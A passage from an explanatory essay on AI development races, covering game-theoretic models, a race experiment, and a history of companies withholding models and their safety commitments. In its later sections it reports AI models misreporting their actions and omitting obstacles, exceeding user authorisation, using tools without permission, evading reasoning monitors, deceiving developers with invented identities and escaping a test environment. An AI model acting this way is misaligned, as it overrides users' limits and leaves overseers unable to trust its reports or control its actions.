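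(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that gives the laggard no reason to undercut it, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.125, and the probability of disaster is 87.5 per cent. If it tried a level of 0.5, the laggard would cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win. A leader that is ahead by 0.6 can maintain a safety level of 0.75, which reduces the probability of disaster to 25 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster.

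In the close race's equilibrium, the laggard's safety is 0.025, exactly 0.1 below the leader's, so the leader has converted its whole lead into safety. It can do this because the race has one finish line, and a wide win is worth no more than a narrow one. If a company's profits grow as it gets further ahead, it has a reason to keep its lead that this model leaves out.

### When rivals cannot see each other

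If each of two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, each team's equilibrium safety is its capability divided by 1 + *e*. With enmity still at 0.8, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.5, whether its rival's capability is 0.8 or 0.3. With full information, it would choose 0.125 against the rival at 0.8 and 0.75 against the rival at 0.3, so secrecy makes the close race safer but the lopsided one more dangerous.

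Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information tends to increase the danger. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the probability of disaster in their model is about 42 per cent when the teams know each other's capabilities, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows even that. A team in complete ignorance has an even chance of winning, so any safety it gives up is quite likely to hurt it. But openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and capabilities vary little.

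The warning about information depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. If a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory and enmity is high, rivals who can see they are close cut safety drastically, as before. If luck matters more, cutting safety gains them little. Rivals who discover they are far apart still compete less, so openness then makes the race safer than secrecy.

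Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of the harm from secrecy, because American officials raced when they believed they were behind. That is right about the 1950s, but the build-up continued after satellite pictures showed that the United States was not behind, which the model would not predict.

### When the laggard takes more risk

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard never wins if the teams can see each other. Its recklessness matters only because it forces the leader to be reckless too. In a draft that the Centre for the Governance of AI circulated in 2022, Stafford and colleagues considered laggards that might deploy a dangerous technology first.

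In one model, two states gain knowledge of the technology in steps, partly by luck. At each step a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy without any danger, which gives both states a reason to wait.

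A laggard that badly wants not to lose, and whose inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning, behaves more recklessly than it would if it caught up. In one worked example, a state at the first level that deploys the best technology it can build runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster at each attempt, while a state at the second level can get the same performance with a 1 per cent risk. Under these conditions, catching up lets the laggard compete more safely, so a level race is less dangerous than one with a clear leader. A laggard that is too weak to have much chance, or doesn't greatly mind losing, waits instead, and the danger rises when it catches up.

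A longer lead is not always safer. The leader has most to fear from a rival that is behind but still capable, and the Soviet managers who put a man in Soyuz 1 fit that description fairly well. Such a rival also lets the leader honestly justify hurrying as a safety measure, because winning quickly removes the chance that the rival will cause a disaster.

Safety research can backfire in the same model. In an example with low enmity, if deploying their best technology carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states hold back while one is ahead. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race.

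These results assume that a laggard's chance of deploying successfully does not depend on how far ahead its rival is. A leader that could block the laggard's attempts would have less to fear from them. Stafford and colleagues also studied only the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, and real rivals may not reach it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that a leader might instead share other discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up one kind of technology.

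In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003), the economist Luís Cabral had found a similar pattern in ordinary research. Firms in his model choose between a research path with predictable progress and a risky one that may put them far ahead or fail. Under certain conditions, the leader takes the predictable path and the laggard takes the risky one. The laggard loses little if the risky path fails because it was already behind, whereas the leader could lose first place.

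"Risky" in Cabral's model means uncertain rather than dangerous, so his result does not show that leaders are naturally careful. Skipping a safety test usually saves a predictable amount of time and adds a small chance of catastrophe. A leader anxious to protect its position might find that trade attractive.

### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

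In the model, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to the marginal-risk argument, that going ahead adds little danger because rivals would create it anyway. The argument holds in the model if a firm's withdrawal would barely change what the others do. It's weaker for a leader whose discoveries the others copy, because its withdrawal would slow them too.

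In the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well. The commitment has to be convincing because a firm that could quietly speed up again would give its rivals no reason to slow down. UChicago Harris reports that where there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as speed.

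Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI product now and testing it first. The first to release gains market share, which can tempt both to release too early. But a release also shows the rival whether similar technology is safe, as the Comet did for Boeing, so each firm may prefer to let the other go first. Firms have more reason to wait when private testing reveals little and the two products are alike. The incentive to wait also depends on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after release and prevent further harm, which is reasonable for most software but not for an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

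### A leader that waits for its rival

In the models so far, firms mostly choose how careful to be while racing for a prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled a race with no finish line and asked directly when a leader would stop and let its rival catch up.

The two firms in the model can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

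Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard works at full speed while it is behind. The leader advances to a point of its choosing, then pauses or slows to the speed of safety research until the laggard catches up, giving up its entire lead. Both firms then move at the speed of safety research.

To see when this would be worthwhile, suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent and cuts its rival's by 10 per cent, while safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Suppose too that each year the leader is beyond what safety research can handle carries the same risk of disaster.

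If both firms race, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. A firm's own extra progress raises its profits by about 10 per cent and its rival's lowers them by about 5 per cent, leaving a gain of 5 per cent a year. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 per cent, racing pays better than pacing together, and no agreement to pace will last.

If the rival will race anyway, a firm that slows down loses the full 10 per cent, so it will slow down alone only if the yearly risk is above 10 per cent. When the yearly risk is between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither will start if it expects the other to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down until a racing rival draws level earns only about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing throughout, but even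 that loss is enough to deter it from slowing down.

These thresholds are high because the firms count only their own lost profits as the harm from a disaster. A leader that also counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at a much lower risk. For a leader to slow down, the risk must also become serious before safety research has fallen too far behind. If the gap is large, even a leader following the pacing strategy keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. This is a problem for plans in which a leader hurries now and saves its lead for a late pause.

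Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. Suppose firms can see each other's models only on release, six months after they are built, and safety research again moves at half the firms' full speed. A firm that secretly starts racing will be three months ahead before its rival can react. Over much of the middle range, pacing survives only if rivals can see new models soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

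This seems to contradict the warning from Armstrong and colleagues that information increases danger. But the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge how fierce the competition is. Firms that can change speed can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping to a slowdown. AI companies can respond to each other, so the case for openness probably applies better to them, at least where a slowdown is already possible.

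*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, suggests that openness is less reliable. In this model, a firm that stops can never restart, and only further development creates danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster. Each firm must also consider whether its rival is rational enough to stop at all, and when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

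### Splitting up the incentive to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to quantify the reasons AI companies have to hurry. It models three companies during a period of recursive self-improvement, which begins with AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 4 per cent.

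Gan separates three motives for speed. A company values success more if it comes sooner. It counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Arriving earlier also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, which Gan calls the contest.

To compare these motives, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce danger before a company accepted it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. The first two motives together would make a company require a reduction of 0.75 percentage points. At the racing pace, companies require a reduction of 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the difference to the contest.

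Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. This share depends on the order in which the motives are removed, because their effects multiply. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the difference. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, that average falls to 44 per cent.

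Much of this follows from how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they chose to do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two motives can't explain. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents his own numbers as a scenario rather than estimates. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would reproduce the assumed pace. The paper gives good reasons to think competition for the prize could matter more than the other motives, but it doesn't measure how much that competition matters to any real company.

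Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about a company that slows down alone. Its rivals only partly match the slowdown, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that slowed every company. Devoting more computing power to safety without slowing down also achieves far less than that rule. If every company had to raise the share it puts into safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent.

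The most surprising result is that companies slow to the pace of the common rule by themselves if they all publish every advance immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. This depends on publication being immediate and complete, and companies with products to sell have little reason to publish that way. In practice, they publish late and leave things out, and rivals abroad can also read what they release.

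### A race game with real players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment on how people behave in such a race. The analysis covered 338 people recruited online, about 44 per cent of them from South Africa. Each played a company competing with one other player's company, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development.

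Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Players also earned more immediately by choosing Unsafe. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each in a round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

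A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The findings about falling behind came from a later search through the data, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

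The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect of being ahead was less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). When the analysis left out each player's first choice, the reduction was about 21 per cent and not significant (*p* = 0.113). If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, a lead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

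The paper's title is therefore too strong. The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from that of the player's character, because players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents. Leaders had already taken more risks, which brought them closer to the prize but also made them more likely to lose it. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random would be a much better test of how leads affect caution.

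The game also left out the shared danger central to most of the models. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and two reckless players could earn more per round than two careful ones. The game can show how people respond to a rival's choices when the rules are clear and the stakes small. Players imitated their rivals, which fits the argument that visible restraint may spread. But this is little evidence of how an AI company's board would act, since a board has lawyers, investors and months to decide.

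### Rushed work on proteins

The best evidence on how professionals behave in races when their careers are at stake comes from structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so each team has to decide whether to keep improving its work or publish before somebody else does.

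Researchers deposit protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these measures to compare the quality of work done under different amounts of competition. They estimated how important each protein was likely to have seemed before anyone solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams, which solved the structures faster but at lower quality.

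Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at scientists in publicly funded consortia, whose job was to solve large numbers of structures and who had less to gain from being first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been about as strong.

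This finding supports an assumption in nearly all the race models, that people will give up quality when they fear being beaten. The scientists were not especially reckless, and they knew that others would use their results. But a poor protein structure is a nuisance that later work can correct. The study also compares more crowded races with less crowded ones, rather than leaders with laggards. Teams often didn't know whether they were ahead, and a team that knew it was ahead might have taken more time.

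## AI models held back from release, 2021 to 2026

Like a team with a nearly finished protein structure, an AI company with a finished model can keep working on it or release it before a rival releases something similar. Since 2021 the leading companies have held models back for between a few weeks and almost two years, often while using them internally.

### LaMDA and ChatGPT

In May 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a language model trained to hold conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public demonstration of their chatbot. Executives refused, at least once on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

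Google used some of the time to make LaMDA safer. A January 2022 paper by Thoppilan and colleagues describes how paid raters marked answers that were harmful or had no basis in fact. The researchers used these ratings to filter LaMDA's answers and taught it to look up facts. Google's staff could use LaMDA throughout. One employee, Blake Lemoine, had been testing it for hateful speech and became convinced that it was conscious. He went public in June 2022, and Google fired him. From August, small groups of outsiders could try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

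By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but wasn't ready to release it. According to the New York Times, its managers worried that a rival might release a chatbot first, so in mid-November they told staff to prepare one quickly from an older model. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November and had a million users within five days.

At a Google staff meeting that December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, replied that Google had similar models but that wrong answers would put its reputation at greater risk than a start-up's, CNBC reported. Google's management soon declared a "code red". In a January 2023 presentation described by The New York Times, Google listed more than twenty planned AI products, promised to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and set up a "green lane" for quicker reviews.

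Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, 22 months after presenting LaMDA. Bard ran on a small version of that model. In an advertisement, it made a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of the team reviewing its risks had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

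AI companies concluded that holding models back put them at a disadvantage. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". Google also became more secretive. According to the Washington Post, Dean told researchers in February 2023 that they could share their work only after Google had turned it into products.

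Holding back its chatbot hurt Google less than it seemed to in the winter of 2022–23. Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, and by March 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model led a popular public ranking of chatbots. Google had lost the chance to own the best-known chatbot, which is a real loss, but it kept its main business and remained among the leading AI developers.

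It's also unclear how much of the delay was due to safety. Google earned most of its money from ads beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for ads. Concern about false or offensive answers was real and well documented before ChatGPT. But after ChatGPT launched, Google released much the same technology within four months, even though the technology had not become much safer.

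### The first Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It explained this in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* and began selling Claude the same month, after a delay of roughly a year.

Anthropic held Claude back mainly to avoid speeding up the race by showing everyone what such a model could do, and less out of worry about harm to users. It said it was releasing Claude because the gap with the best public models had narrowed. This kind of caution ends when the company is no longer ahead. Waiting probably set Anthropic back a great deal, since ChatGPT won the public recognition that Claude might have had, though nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic was also small and had no consumer product, so it might have launched Claude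 badly.

In an October 2023 paper on how AI companies can signal their intentions, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Helen Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her about the paper. The delay can't have done much to calm the race at the time, because few people knew about it and OpenAI, which didn't, could hardly follow Anthropic's example.

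OpenAI's own most careful release was GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, spent more than six months making it safer, and released it on 14 March 2023. More than fifty outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. OpenAI reported that after this work GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. OpenAI's staff meanwhile used GPT-4 for programming, sales and customer support.

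Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine on 7 February, five weeks before the official release, so the public was already using the model without knowing it. The Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. The six months of testing did not fully protect the public from an unfinished GPT-4, because Microsoft already had the model and had its own reasons to hurry.

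OpenAI also asked forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might affect the race, which few companies in any of the earlier races had done. According to the report OpenAI published with the model, the forecasters thought that waiting another six months and announcing it more quietly would reduce the risk of speeding up the race. OpenAI did not wait another six months. It had already launched ChatGPT quietly, and remarked that a quiet launch may not help much when anyone can try the new abilities.

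### From months to days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," one staff member said. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

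In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, and that some testers of the forthcoming o3 had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", and OpenAI pointed to tests it had automated.

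These figures are not quite comparable. The six months for GPT-4 ran from the end of training to release and included ordinary improvements as well as tests, while the week for GPT-4o covered only one set of tests. Some outside testers had longer than others with o3, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks. Automated tests are faster, and a company that releases a slightly better model every few months has less new to check each time. But automation can't explain why OpenAI set the launch date first, as happened with Soyuz 1, and arranged a party before the results were in.

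Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, three weeks before it published any safety report on the model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the rivalry between the United States and China, warns that close competition from China would push companies to release models faster and with less care. The pressure to release GPT-4o, though, seems to have come from Google, another California company.

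In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an "open-weight" model, one that anybody can download and alter. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes Altman's announcement, made a few days before the planned launch, that the company needed to run more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. The tests took about three weeks. Researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it fell below the company's threshold for high risk. An open-weight model is a special case because its maker can't withdraw it after release. OpenAI was also behind Chinese companies in open-weight models, so it had no lead to lose by waiting.

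### Selected customers only

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic limited access so that people who maintain widely used software could fix its flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The partners used the time well. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox web browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An ordinary delay, with the model withheld from everyone, could not have produced this result. Anthropic chose the example for a paper that argues for keeping ahead of China, but outsiders can check the number of fixes fairly easily.

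Five months later, the most capable version was still restricted. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public but kept the accompanying Mythos 5.1 for chosen organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Anthropic could still use Mythos itself and earn money from the partners, and a company short of computing power also has a commercial reason to ration its most expensive model. Anthropic therefore gave up some sales because of a named danger, but fewer than the word "withheld" suggests.

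OpenAI soon did something similar. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and would test it for longer, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped internal activity that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later, starting with businesses so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the model better than Anthropic's most advanced models.

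OpenAI spent those weeks mostly on safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists tighter isolation of the model, monitoring of everything it did inside the company, and an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as people want it to. A model must pass this test before staff can use it. That requirement is unusual, because most of the caution in this history began only when a model was about to reach customers.

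By then Google was also restricting a model with strong hacking skills to approved defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's note for business customers, observes that companies can now buy less capability than the laboratories know their models have. When all the leaders restrict the same ability at about the same time, none of them loses much by it. Merck and Sankyo were in that position in 1980, when both halted development of their drugs because of the same rumour.

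### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The model did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of test. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, writes that it did not always report its actions truthfully. It also sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorised, and tried to use outside tools or services without permission, even where this might be unsafe. The false reports make the unauthorised actions harder to correct, because the user may not know about them.

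OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra 6.1 is one of the clearest cases of restraint in any of these races. Less than a month earlier, the company had said it was ahead of Anthropic. Its own tests had identified the danger before the decision, which was embarrassing because it came the day before OpenAI's annual event for developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. On the day of OpenAI's decision, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, although this was a cheaper model for everyday work and not a direct replacement for Astra 6.1. Anthropic had said in August that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

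OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had recently broken into other organisations' systems, and its head was about to meet President Trump along with the heads of other AI companies. It also had a commercial reason, because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so OpenAI could not have counted on gaining from one. Safety was very probably the main reason for its caution, though not the only one.

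OpenAI's sacrifice was short-lived. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay, while others wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both descriptions are fair, because GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model (the underlying network before its final training) for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at the end of October.

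GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers got a better model two and a half to seven weeks later than they otherwise would have. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). There is little sign that OpenAI lost its position.

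It is less clear that the extra weeks made the model much safer. In OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most alignment tests. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. It was also better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the report, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models can do more damage and are better at noticing when they are being tested. This seems right, although OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and other safeguards.

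The comparison also depends on GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, had found it better behaved than its predecessor, with about half as many serious warnings across 54,000 simulated tasks. The institute noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently elsewhere, but the standard that GPT-6.1 missed was still not very high.

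### What withholding leaves unchanged

If a leader is nine months ahead and keeps its newest model from the public for three months while its researchers carry on as before, it is still nine months ahead in capability. Its lead may grow if rivals had been learning from its products. Anthropic complains, for example, that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, which they can't do with a model they can't reach. The leader gives up sales, and perhaps some customers for good, but it can give its researchers the many chips it would have needed to serve customers.

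OpenAI gave up some progress in the summer of 2026, when it stopped some of its training runs for two weeks. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was different, because work on the next version continued. A company can delay releases without slowing development, so even a long record of delays can't show that it would give up its lead in capability.

Withholding a model protects people from some dangers. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't get, and Project Glasswing shows how much repair work can be done while a model is withheld. Withholding offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves by itself or is stolen. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models that played a key part was never released and that OpenAI later deactivated it. Delaying its public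 launch would not have prevented the break-in.

The difference will matter more as models do more of the research. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has sold with a "High" ability to improve AI, and its staff were using the model before the public could. A company could keep such a model to itself and use it to build the next one sooner. Customers, governments and rivals would then know less about how far ahead the company was. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long gap between building an AI model and showing it makes an agreement to slow down hard to keep.

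OpenAI has for years made a reasonable argument for releasing models early. Millions of users find faults that a few dozen testers miss, and society has time to adjust to each step. Bing's chatbot supports the point about finding faults, though its users had not agreed to test it. The argument works best while mistakes do little harm and the company can withdraw the model.

Rules about internal use come closer to slowing development. OpenAI's staff are not supposed to be able to use a model that fails the company's alignment test, so a failure should delay research that depends on the model as well as its launch. According to Ray, Jain said in September that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company decided not to sell it.

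## What AI companies promised to do if they were ahead

A company that delays a launch can keep building its next model, so a promise of caution is worth most when it covers development as well as release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published conditions under which they would stop or wait. Each has also allowed itself to do less if its competitors are careless, and only Anthropic has made a promise that depends on being ahead.

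### Standing aside for a rival

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 covers the opposite situation, where someone else is ahead. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

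If a leader's closest rival kept such a promise, the leader could slow down without fear of that rival overtaking it. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify, and it has kept competing with every company near it. The promise was also easy to make in 2018, when AGI seemed far away and OpenAI had nothing to sell.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk was still "critical". The April 2025 version added an exception that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also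 keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

A leader can't use this exception for a danger that only its own model poses, because no rival has released anything comparable. As written, OpenAI's rules are therefore strictest when it is ahead. But a company that is behind overall might still allow OpenAI to use the exception by releasing a model with one dangerous ability and no safeguards.

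Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser equivalent, which doesn't require a rival to release anything dangerous first. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they do much less good unless everyone adopts them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

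### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, when no other public model matched its four-month-old GPT-4, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. It warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody knew how to control it, and it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to solve the problem within four years. OpenAI could have kept this promise whatever its rivals did, but doing so would have meant giving up some of its lead, because chips that run alignment research can't train more capable models at the same time.

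The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing anonymous sources, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

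The wording also gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that became a smaller share of the total each time the company bought more chips. OpenAI also set no timetable for handing it over, so outsiders could not check in the first year whether it was on track.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

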